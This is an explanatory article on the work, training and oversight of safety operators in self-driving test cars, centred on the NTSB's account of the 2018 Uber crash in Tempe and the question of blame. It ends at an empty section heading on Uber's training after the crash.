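# Safety operators in self-driving test vehicles: training, incentives and oversight

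## What does a safety operator do, and how does the job differ from driving or riding?

A safety operator is the person in a self-driving test vehicle who watches the automated system and takes over when it errs. Developers pay operators to sit behind the wheel for hours at a time, on ordinary streets, while the car drives itself. Much of the public record about the work comes from the investigation of a single crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator in the driver's seat struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona.

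The operator supervises an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate without a human driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At levels 1 and 2, the system does part of the driving and a person does the rest. SAE counts only levels 3 to 5 as an ADS, because those systems can perform the complete driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people, but not choosing the destination. Robotaxi developers mostly aim at level 4, where the ADS needs no human backup but works only within set conditions, such as certain streets, speeds or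 hours, which engineers call the operational design domain.

Developers can do much of their testing away from the public. In its best-practice guide for operators (AVSC, 2019), the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends that they first test components, run simulations and drive on closed tracks. But even tens of millions of miles on a private track would reveal little, because public roads are so much more chaotic, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. A few flawless hours of driving also prove almost nothing, because human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. The developer therefore has to test the unfinished system in real traffic for a long time, with someone there to catch its mistakes.

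Safety operators go by many names. Uber called them "vehicle operators" until the Tempe crash and "mission specialists" afterwards. Lyft had "pilots", according to Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated*, and Tesla has "safety monitors". Journalists tend to write "safety driver" or "test driver". SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) uses the clumsy but accurate formal title "in-vehicle fallback test driver".

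### One shift

Two accounts together give a fair picture of an operator's working day. The *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) investigation of the Tempe crash, describes Uber's operation there. Uber had 254 operators for 40 test cars, in ten teams on staggered shifts, and the cars mostly drove one 11.2-mile loop downtown. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed all six operators of an automated minibus, and the man who trained them. The minibus carried passengers in Oxfordshire, England, in 2023.

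An operator's day at Uber included a briefing on the latest tests and software changes. The briefing matters because an update can change how the car behaves at a junction the operator has passed many times. On the minibus, operators ran checks before the first trip, and AVSC's training outline also includes a walk around the vehicle.

Then the operator engages the ADS. On the minibus, operators did this with a few touches on a screen after driving by hand out of the terminus forecourt, which the system could not at first manage. One operator found the next few seconds "a bit scary", because the bus accelerated quickly to 20 mph. AVSC wants operators to learn to recognise at any moment whether the ADS is on, because an operator who wrongly believes it is on leaves nobody driving the car.

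From here, the operator's job is to watch. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake the whole time. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018) describes much the same posture at other companies, with fingers lightly cupped around the wheel, and a usual limit of about two hours in the seat. Operators have to spot danger on the road themselves, as any driver does, because they cannot count on a warning. Uber's ADS in 2018 had no way to alert the operator when it determined that the car needed emergency braking, as Popular Science reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings.

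The minibus operators could take over with one movement, by pressing the brake, turning the wheel or pressing the throttle, and they mostly used the brake. Their instruction was "if in doubt, take back control". Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, had a "no heroes" policy, meaning that operators should not let the car get close to trouble just to see how it would respond. Axios found that most takeovers happened because the operator judged a situation tricky, and the minibus operators' takeovers fit this pattern. They took over for roadworks that appeared without notice, at a bridge with traffic signals where their instructions called for manual driving, and ahead of an entrance where the bus tended to brake hard. They took over more often with passengers aboard or traffic behind them, for the sake of comfort and the timetable. They were also under mild pressure not to take over,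 since the trainer said the developer liked the bus to stay in autonomous mode as much as possible, with safety first.

After a takeover, the operator is an ordinary driver until the ADS goes back on. California's regulations call the switch to manual control a "disengagement" when a failure or a safety concern prompts it. People also use the word whenever the ADS is switched off, including at the planned end of a test, so AVSC avoids it.

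Operators also record what happens during the drive. Uber's operators tagged errors and near misses on a tablet in the car and completed driving reports for the engineers. In a two-person crew, a co-pilot in the front passenger seat usually makes the annotations on a laptop. Uber began to phase out the co-pilot role in autumn 2017, which left the tablet to the person who was also watching the road. Shifts ended with a 10- to 15-minute debrief with a supervisor.

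Some operators also deal with the public. Uber's operators picked up paying customers until November 2017, and Lyft's explained the technology to passengers before the ride but could not talk during it. The job also carries a risk of injury. Richman (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox vehicles injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work.

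### Four positions in a car

It helps to set the operator beside the three people whose jobs look most similar.

| Position | Must notice | Can control | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver | The road, other people, the car's response | Steering, speed and route, continuously | Their own driving |
| Passenger | Nothing about the driving | The destination, perhaps a request to stop | Their own conduct |
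| Co-pilot | Road signs, the route, abnormal driving, the state of the computer | Only what they say and record | Clear warnings and accurate notes |
| Safety operator | All that a driver notices, plus what the ADS is doing and may do next | Whether to take over, and after that everything | Safety in and around the vehicle, including manoeuvres the operator did not choose |

The last cell in the table is unusual because the operator is responsible for decisions that someone else's software makes, and has only one way to change them. AVSC says the operator's "sole responsibility" is to ensure safe operation while the ADS has the driving task. The trainer on the minibus project said his operators were legally as responsible as the driver of a conventional bus, though how courts and investigators have actually divided the blame is a separate matter.

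AVSC splits the job into two duties, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one. An ordinary driver has plenty of practice at the second. The first is unfamiliar, because drivers already know what they are about to do. An operator has to predict the car's next move, compare it with what would be safe, and decide whether to intervene while there is still time. At 40 mph, the top speed on the minibus route, the bus travels about 18 metres for each second the operator spends wondering whether it will correct itself.

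Before the minibus interviews, Calvert, Parkin and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research on choosing and training operators for automated buses. As Flower and colleagues summarise it, the review identified several abilities that the job requires but driving does not teach: resuming control rapidly, keeping up driving skills that get little use, switching confidently between modes, and trusting the system to the right degree. Riding as a passenger seems unlikely to teach them either.

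The minibus operators had to learn when to take control, more than how to do it. Their trainer thought most people's natural reaction was the correct one, and the whole course took less than two days. All six had driven buses for 4 to 16 years, yet at first they took control "for every small reason", largely because the bus ran closer to the kerb, or further from it, than they would have driven. One took two or three weeks (four to six working days) to feel comfortable. Another decided that if the bus drifted, he would wait until it began to cross the white line. If it came out of a junction on the wrong side of the road, he let it settle when the road was empty and took over when it wasn't. A third said he had always steered away from the kerb until the last week, when he left the wheel alone and found that the bus did not hit it.

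Each of these lessons came from making a decision with the controls in reach and then seeing what happened. A passenger sees the same kerb but doesn't have to decide anything. A co-pilot learns the route and much of how the system tends to behave, which is useful, but when a co-pilot calls out a hazard, the person in the driver's seat decides what to do. The co-pilot doesn't have to judge how long to wait, or feel the wheel turn the wrong way and correct it. This is partly why Argo's instructors deliberately caused faults on a test track, for instance by making the wheel swing hard left with the trainee in the driver's seat.

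This inference rests on thin evidence. Six hand-picked volunteers described their own experience, and nobody measured how quickly they took over or compared them with former passengers or co-pilots. Experience may also teach operators to intervene too late. One operator said the bus mounted the kerb at a roundabout while he held off because it usually corrected itself. Flower and colleagues record no safety incidents or near misses in the trial, so presumably nobody counted this as either. It does suggest that operators can find it hard to distinguish knowing the system's habits from trusting it too much.

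### Owners of assisted cars, and people in remote offices

A safety operator's job differs from that of an owner using driver assistance, though both may sit with their hands near the wheel while the car steers. SAE has called levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" since its 2021 revision, as Autonomous Vehicle International noted, and the person they support is still the driver. The owner is using a finished product to get somewhere, and no employer briefs them, sets a shift or asks for a report afterwards. The operator supervises a prototype and produces data for its makers, who intend it to do all of the driving eventually. AVSC's guide does not cover levels 1 and 2.

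Tesla's robotaxi service doesn't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. In September 2025 the company moved its safety monitors into the driver's seat, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Robotaxi Tech Is So Revolutionary, It's Moving The 'Safety Monitor'*, a sarcastic article that relays reporting by Electrek. Jalopnik argued that Tesla was in effect running a level 2 system with an employee as the legal driver. Whether or not that label was right, the person in that seat was doing a safety operator's job, because they were paid to watch Tesla's system drive and correct it.

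Unlike a safety operator in the vehicle, a remote assistant works from an office and guides a vehicle when its software meets something confusing. SAE separates this from remote driving, in which a person operates the vehicle from a distance. *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*, published in The News International in early 2026, reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has confirmed it has 70 remote assistants for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 cars to each assistant. Nobody can watch 43 roads at once and be ready to brake, so the ADS in those cars has to handle sudden dangers itself.

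### Which fleets still carry operators

Waymo's fleet, the largest, runs without safety operators. It had around 4,000 driverless vehicles by October 2026, and Amazon's Zoox had about 100, according to Understanding Robots. All of Tesla's robotaxis in California had a person behind the wheel, as state regulators required, while a growing share of its Texas fleet had nobody in that seat. By mid-November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register for driverless operation, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though registration does not mean a car is carrying riders.

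Newer programmes still begin with an operator. Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro started supervised testing in December 2025 and went driverless in four Silicon Valley cities on 24 November 2026, according to *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver* (De Boer, 2026). Uber employees are due to ride next, and the public in early 2027. Lucid has supplied more than 100 cars for this phase, but some of them may still have people on board, according to *Uber Robotaxis Are Now Driving Without Humans* (Miles, 2026).

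## What happened in Tempe in 2018, and who was held responsible?

In 2018, Uber was building its own self-driving system and testing it in Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, one of its test cars struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She died at the scene, in the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving vehicle. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and was not hurt.

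The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators had the ADS's logs from Uber, video from inside and outside the car, streaming records from Vasquez's account, and interviews with her and other Uber staff. They checked the logged speed and movement against Volvo's separate recorders, and the figures agreed. However, they had only Uber's data on how the ADS classified Herzberg.

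### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of the test loop and had driven itself for the 19 minutes since the last takeover. The road was dry and lit, with a speed limit of 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from a wide landscaped median. Red bricks there formed an X that looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north.

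The sequence below combines the ADS log with the NTSB's analysis of the video of Vasquez's face.

| Seconds before impact | ADS classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Not yet detected | None | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, outside the car's path | 44 mph, about 350 feet away |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser sensor) | Stationary | |
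| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Car leaves a curve, about 243 feet away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | ADS plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; braking suppression begins |
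| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the ADS plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the ADS; 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early, and the ADS tracked her until the collision but failed to predict where she would go. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the ADS first sorted each object into a class, then assigned most classes a likely goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane. The ADS combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its previous locations) to generate possible paths.

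However, each time the ADS changed Herzberg's classification, it stopped using her past movement to predict her path, even though she was walking across the road the whole time. When it classified her as a "vehicle" or a "bicycle", it predicted that she would move along the left lane once the label had lasted a moment. When it classified her as "other", it assigned her no goal and so treated her as stationary. The ADS did not predict that she would be in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact.

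A correct label might not have been enough, because Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. The ADS could predict such a crossing only from the person's measured movement, and only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian. This gap was strange because Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course included dummies that stepped into the road.

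### Why the car left emergencies to the operator

Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or deceleration that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The situation met that definition by 1.2 seconds before impact. The car could brake harder than 0.71 g, as it averaged 0.92 g under full braking in police tests on that stretch of road.

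In an emergency, Uber's software first held back the brakes for one second, a delay the company called "action suppression". Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, since an unfinished system that brakes hard for nonexistent hazards is also dangerous. The delay gave the ADS time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began.

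After the pause, the ADS braked up to its limit if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as it could just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late to be useful. Earlier in the trip, Vasquez had taken control three seconds after an alert that the ADS was about to disengage.

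Both the one-second suppression of braking and the ADS's braking limits mattered in Herzberg's death. When the suppression began, the ADS had 1.2 seconds left before impact, but at the permitted rate of build-up it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration. Braking at once would have made the impact slower, but the car would probably still have hit her. It had a better chance of avoiding her in the four seconds before the suppression began.

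Uber's own simulation supports this account. The company reran the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing mid-block. In the simulation, the automated driving system identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber was testing its fix on the crash that had prompted it, so the result is better evidence of what went wrong than of how the new software would handle other unexpected situations.

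The XC90 also came with Volvo's collision-avoidance system, City Safety, which warns the driver and then brakes for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person was driving but was switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on. Press accounts tended to conflate this with the suppression of Uber's own braking. Fortune (2019), for example, said a braking system had been disabled to reduce "the potential for erratic behavior". The NTSB's final report treated the two decisions separately. Volvo and Uber told investigators that City Safety was off because both companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not rank competing commands from two systems.

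Volvo then simulated the crash with City Safety on and no response from the driver, in 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulation favoured City Safety because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it had replaced.

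The technical conflict between Uber's ADS and City Safety was real, but Uber could solve it. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its radars used a different frequency, the brakes could prioritise between commands, and City Safety stayed on. In March, only the operator could stop the car in an emergency that the ADS could not handle within its own limits.

### Where the operator was looking

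The NTSB used footage from the inward-facing camera to measure where Vasquez was looking during the car's 39 minutes or so on public roads. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes and stopped in traffic for 7.5. While it was moving, she spent 34% of the time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

The operator's longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of Mill Avenue. A car at the speed limit there travels a third of a mile in that time. In about the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final glance began six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds.

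The camera recorded which way Vasquez was looking, but the bottom of the console was outside its view, so the claim that she was looking at a phone depends on other evidence. The video shows her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it in the bottom of the console about 15 minutes before the drive. Tempe police also obtained records from streaming companies, which show that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., a period that covers the whole trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) cites authorities who said the show was *The Voice*.

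Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". In her NTSB interview she said that her personal phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log showed that nobody had touched it for about 19 minutes and that it had displayed nothing that needed a response.

In 2023, her lawyers told the court that she had been reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone resting on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, NHPR reported. This version is harder to dismiss than the tablet story, because the streaming records establish that the show was playing, and she could have listened to a singing contest without watching it. But it differs from her own earlier account of where both phones were, and the NTSB concluded that the phone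 in the console was her personal one. If she was reading a work message, Uber would look somewhat worse, but her own position would change less because the company's rules prohibited phone use and texting in general.

The dashcam footage may understate how much time an attentive operator would have had to stop. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same Volvo could see another officer, who stood in dark clothes with a bicycle near the median, from 637 feet away. The driver was travelling at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but not how quickly an unsuspecting person would have noticed her.

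The NTSB's more careful estimate allowed for an attentive person missing Herzberg until the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a curve tend not to look far outside their lane. By then she had just entered the lane to the left of the car's. The car could have stopped short of her if the operator had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Counting from the first radar detection, the operator had about 3.5 seconds to brake. The NTSB put the time available at between two and four seconds. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, which was too late to stop short of Herzberg.

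Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that police ignored the well-documented gap in performance between people who supervise self-driving cars and people who drive ordinary ones. The objection has some merit. An ordinary driver who sees a pedestrian starts to brake, but a supervisor may first wait to see whether the car will brake, as the minibus operators in Oxfordshire learned to do, and that wait could easily use up two seconds. So the NTSB's estimate probably slightly overstates how likely an attentive operator was to prevent the crash. But this doesn't seem to help Vasquez, who was not watching the road during those seconds.

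### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal ...". It ruled out fatigue, impairment, inexperience and mechanical faults. Nobody tested Vasquez for drugs or alcohol, although Uber's policy called for a test after a crash. The finding on impairment relies on the judgment of a police specialist who examined her at the scene and saw no grounds for a test.

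The NTSB then named five contributing factors, three of them at Uber, and it traced those three to an inadequate safety culture.

- **Poor assessment of risk.** Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had that duty on top of his or her own job, without experience in safety management. Uber could have anticipated that its ADS would misread some pedestrians, and it removed safeguards without fully replacing them.
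- **Poor oversight of operators.** Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched Vasquez's before the crash.
- **No adequate defence against automation complacency.** This is the poorer monitoring that sets in when people come to expect an automated system to work. Without a co-pilot, Vasquez also had no second pair of eyes and nobody beside her to remind her to pay attention.
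- **Herzberg's crossing.** She crossed outside a crosswalk, in front of an approaching car, which broke Arizona law. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment, and the NTSB thought this had possibly affected her judgement.
- **Insufficient oversight by Arizona's Department of Transportation.** A company testing with a person aboard did not have to apply for permission or submit a safety plan.

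Visual Expert argues that this ordering contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which emphasises how badly people supervise automation and then gives a supervisor's inattention as the cause. The NTSB's findings support this criticism, because they describe Vasquez's prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". A company that sets up such a job should expect its typical effects, so it would have been reasonable to put Uber's arrangements first and the operator second.

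The two statements are compatible, because a person can do something foreseeable and still be the immediate cause of what follows. "Probable cause" is a term from accident investigation. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and it does not intend the order of its findings as a ranking of guilt. US law also bars parties from using its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the findings but added a statement in which he attributed complacency to Uber's managers as well as to Vasquez. He noted that she had completed the route 73 times, which helps to explain why she would risk looking away. He thought the managers had made a similar mistake when they stopped putting a second person in the car because testing was going well. Uber's crash record could easily have encouraged them. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes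 and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Landsberg refused to call Herzberg's death an accident because he considered everything about it predictable except the time and place.

### The decision on Uber, the case against Vasquez and the settlement

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had worked with Uber before. To avoid a conflict of interest, they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, wrote on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She cited a thorough review of the evidence but gave no other reasons. National news coverage of the decision included Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*.

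Once Polk had decided not to charge Uber, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest, so she returned the case there for a decision on other charges. She also recommended that police get an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because she thought the collision video was probably misleading. She wrote her letter more than eight months before the NTSB published its conclusions about Uber's safety culture. Those conclusions might not have changed her decision, since weak safety management is not necessarily a crime.

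Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, two and a half years after the crash, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. A conviction on that charge would have meant at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*, and up to eight, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023).

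The case never went to trial. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation and no prison time. The offence was an "undesignated felony", so a court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

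According to NHPR's report on the hearing, Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said that Uber should share the blame. He argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually with Vasquez alone in the car. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady answered that the defendant "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, later called the sentence appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors.

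The plea establishes Vasquez's legal guilt, but it does not settle which phone she was looking at and gives little indication of how a jury would have divided responsibility between her and her employer. She had strong reasons to avoid a trial whatever she believed about the evidence. Newmobility.news reported that Vasquez, who is transgender, feared assault if sent to a men's prison.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune and the Arizona State Law Journal, so their claim didn't lead to a court ruling on Uber's conduct either.

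Arizona's governor had the state suspend Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the company kept its self-driving cars off all public roads for nine months. It closed the Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid off its operators there, including Vasquez.

### Did the blame fall on the person with the least control?

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

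Other people wrote the software that discarded Herzberg's tracking history and decided that the ADS should delay braking for a second without sounding an alert. Others switched off City Safety, removed the co-pilot and left the camera recordings unwatched. Each of these decisions made the outcome depend more heavily on Vasquez's attention, but she was the only person prosecutors charged. Lauren Smiley's magazine feature on the case is partly about how powerful interests shaped the operator's fate, according to Longreads' *I'm the Operator* (2022).

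The argument for blaming Vasquez is that she chose to look away, and an operator doesn't need to understand path prediction to know not to watch a television show at the wheel. Uber banned phone use while driving, covered the ban in the first week of training and treated a violation as grounds for dismissal. Smiley describes a poster in the garage, in True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, that showed a driver looking at a phone with the slogan "It Can Wait". Arizona law also prohibits drivers from viewing a video screen.

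The timing strengthens this reply. Vasquez put the phone in the console before leaving the garage, and the show was already playing when she reached the public road. That looks like a chosen distraction rather than an involuntary lapse. It would be more natural to blame the monotony of the job if she had started the drive attentive and lost focus after half an hour. Complacency may well have built up over her 73 earlier trips on the route. That would explain why watching the show felt safe to her, but she would still have chosen to do it.

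Vasquez's responsibility depends largely on what "control" means. She had no control over the design of the car or the test programme, but during the last few seconds she had more control than anyone else because she had a working brake pedal in front of her. The Arizona State Law Journal raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect someone in her position to respond instantly. Her job was to watch the road throughout the trip, and someone doing that would have had a few seconds to respond. The expectation would clearly be unreasonable if her job had instead been to react to the alert.

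The idea of a moral crumple zone is a weak defence of Vasquez. It would fit an operator who was watching the road, hesitated because the car usually braked by itself, and then faced a homicide charge.

It works better as a criticism of where the legal process stopped. On the NTSB's evidence, Herzberg would probably have survived, or been hit far less hard, if Vasquez had watched the road or if Uber had found a way to keep City Safety running. Prosecutors brought a criminal case only over Vasquez's failure to watch the road. That result is defensible, because a person who breaks a clear rule is much easier to prosecute than a company whose risky decisions were spread over many people and had technical reasons behind them. But ease of prosecution is a poor guide to who contributed most. Uber's managers also had months to think about their decisions, and they knew the phone ban alone did not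 keep operators' eyes on the road, because they had already caught 18 operators breaking it.

Uber could also reverse the decisions that had increased the risk. Before its cars returned to public roads in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, stopped suppressing emergency braking and installed a camera system that alerted inattentive operators. Prosecutors charged Vasquez 21 months after the cars returned.

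## What training do operators receive before they take the driver's seat?

Rafaela Vasquez had passed Uber's three-week course for operators less than eight months before the crash in Tempe. Other courses have run from under two days to a college semester. The core material is mostly the same: how to handle the vehicle, what the automated driving system (ADS) does badly, and how to take over from it. The courses differ more in whom they admit and how much time they spend teaching operators to stay attentive.

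### Whom Uber hired

Uber advertised the job on its website and through a recruiting agency. Applicants went through an interview, a criminal background check and a written test of driving knowledge, according to the operations file from the NTSB's investigation. They needed one year of driving experience, or three if they were 21 or 22. Uber rejected anyone who had more than three minor violations (such as speeding) or any major one (such as driving with a suspended licence) in the previous three years, or a serious one (such as drunk driving) in the previous seven. Operators did not need a commercial licence, because the Volvo was too light to count as a commercial vehicle.

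These requirements were only slightly stricter than those for Uber's ordinary ride-hailing drivers, who also had to be at least 21 and have a year of licensed driving and an acceptable driving record. Vasquez had driven part-time for Uber's ride-hailing service from September 2015 to April 2017, and had otherwise worked mostly in online content and moderation. She had two speeding violations in the three years before Uber hired her as a safety operator, which was within the limit.

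Uber's official policy was also to screen recruits for drugs, but only operators who started by May 2017 had been tested before employment. Vasquez joined in June and had not been.

### Three weeks in July 2017

Vasquez's course had three blocks: onboarding in Tempe from 5 to 7 July, a closed track in Pittsburgh from 10 to 14 July, and public roads in Tempe from 17 to 28 July.

Most trainees also spent the first week in Pittsburgh, but scheduling problems kept her at home. The standard week had three classroom days on company policies, procedures and values, and two days getting used to the test car and driving it by hand. Her onboarding lasted only three days. She probably did the manual driving during the track week, though the dates alone don't confirm it.

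The operations file dates the operator's briefing on the phone ban to the week of 12 June, but Uber did not hire her until 23 June. Uber had no record that she had received or signed the phone policy itself. She had agreed to the ban by signing a general form promising to follow the driver programme's rules, but the paperwork does not show how much time her class spent on the ban.

Uber had to describe its training when it applied for a California test permit in early 2017, and Jalopnik's *Here's What You Have To Do To Get Behind The Wheel* published the application, which covers the track week in more detail. Uber's lawyers claimed parts of the training manual as a trade secret, then withdrew most of the objection. The manual describes a five-day programme in Pittsburgh with 7.5 hours in a classroom and about 33.5 hours in cars on a closed course. Trainees began with a ride in a self-driving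 car and a set of "error scenarios", which were presumably staged system faults. By the second day they were practising in the cars and dealing with the errors themselves. Uber did not specify how trainees' hours in the cars were split between driving and sitting in the passenger seat.

The NTSB's final report adds that trainees practised on the track making decisions around aggressive drivers, people who ignored the rules and jaywalkers, some of them played by the motorised dummies. Instructors taught them to start up and supervise the ADS, explained its limits, and showed them how to tag events on the tablet. They also taught the hovering posture, which Uber intended to promote vigilance and speed up a takeover. The week ended with a written test and a driving test. Trainees who scored below a set level left the programme, but Uber's filing does not give the level.

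Back in Tempe, each trainee learned the local routes and carried passengers with an experienced operator who acted as a mentor. According to the filing, this stage took 35 hours in the car, split between riding along and driving with an experienced co-pilot. It lasted one week according to the final report and two according to the operations file, and Vasquez's dates fit two weeks. At the end, the mentor either approved the trainee or asked for more training. Uber's files record that Vasquez passed everything.

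The training in Uber's filing adds up to about 76 hours, 68.5 of them in a car. Three or so weeks of instruction, with track time, staged errors, several tests and a mentor, is a serious course by the standards of most driving jobs. Preparation for hours of uneventful watching is harder to find. The filing's stated goal was for operators to "smoothly transition" between automated and manual driving. Trainees learned to scan for pedestrians and anticipate trouble, but they practiced for hazards while already looking at the road, since a trainee waiting on a track for a dummy to step out has little temptation to look away.

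Uber's operator training did not cover fatigue. Before the crash, the company's only communication on the subject was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without punishment.

### From two seats to one

Uber trained Vasquez to work in a two-person crew and taught recruits both positions. It dropped the co-pilot in autumn 2017 to run more cars, reasoning that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for the operator in the driver's seat to do alone.

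According to the NTSB's operations file, Uber trained Vasquez for single-operator work and moved her to it on 25 October 2017. Neither the file's account of the change nor the one in the final report describes the lessons, gives the hours or mentions a test, so the training could have been anything from a track session to a short demonstration of the tablet.

The two documents also describe her earlier role differently. According to the final report, she began her training as an "event tagger", or co-pilot, and became a single operator in October. According to the operations file, she passed the full operator course, which covered both seats, in July and picked up numerous passengers before November. She more likely alternated between the seats, as crews at the time did, before operating alone than had little experience in the driver's seat until October.

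So the October change required no new driving skills, but she now had to watch the road and log events without help, decide when logging could wait, and stay alert with nobody to talk to. A mentor can demonstrate the logging, but a trainee can't practise working alone with a mentor in the passenger seat. Uber could instead have reviewed the inward-facing camera's footage of each operator's first solo shifts.

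By the night of the crash, she had driven Uber's test cars for 234 hours, 152 of them with the ADS on. The loop through downtown Tempe made up 18% of her driving time. She was therefore well past the novice stage, and the gap in the record has more to do with a change in working conditions than with a lack of practice.

The Oxfordshire minibus trial handled the same step differently. Its operators worked mostly in pairs, taking turns at the wheel. After several weeks, most but not all of them felt that they no longer needed a colleague on board. Flower and colleagues report that the bus company then let each operator choose whether to work alone or in a pair. That is a sensible way to accommodate differences in confidence, but it relies on operators judging their own ability to stay alert, which they may misjudge.

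### What Uber taught after the crash

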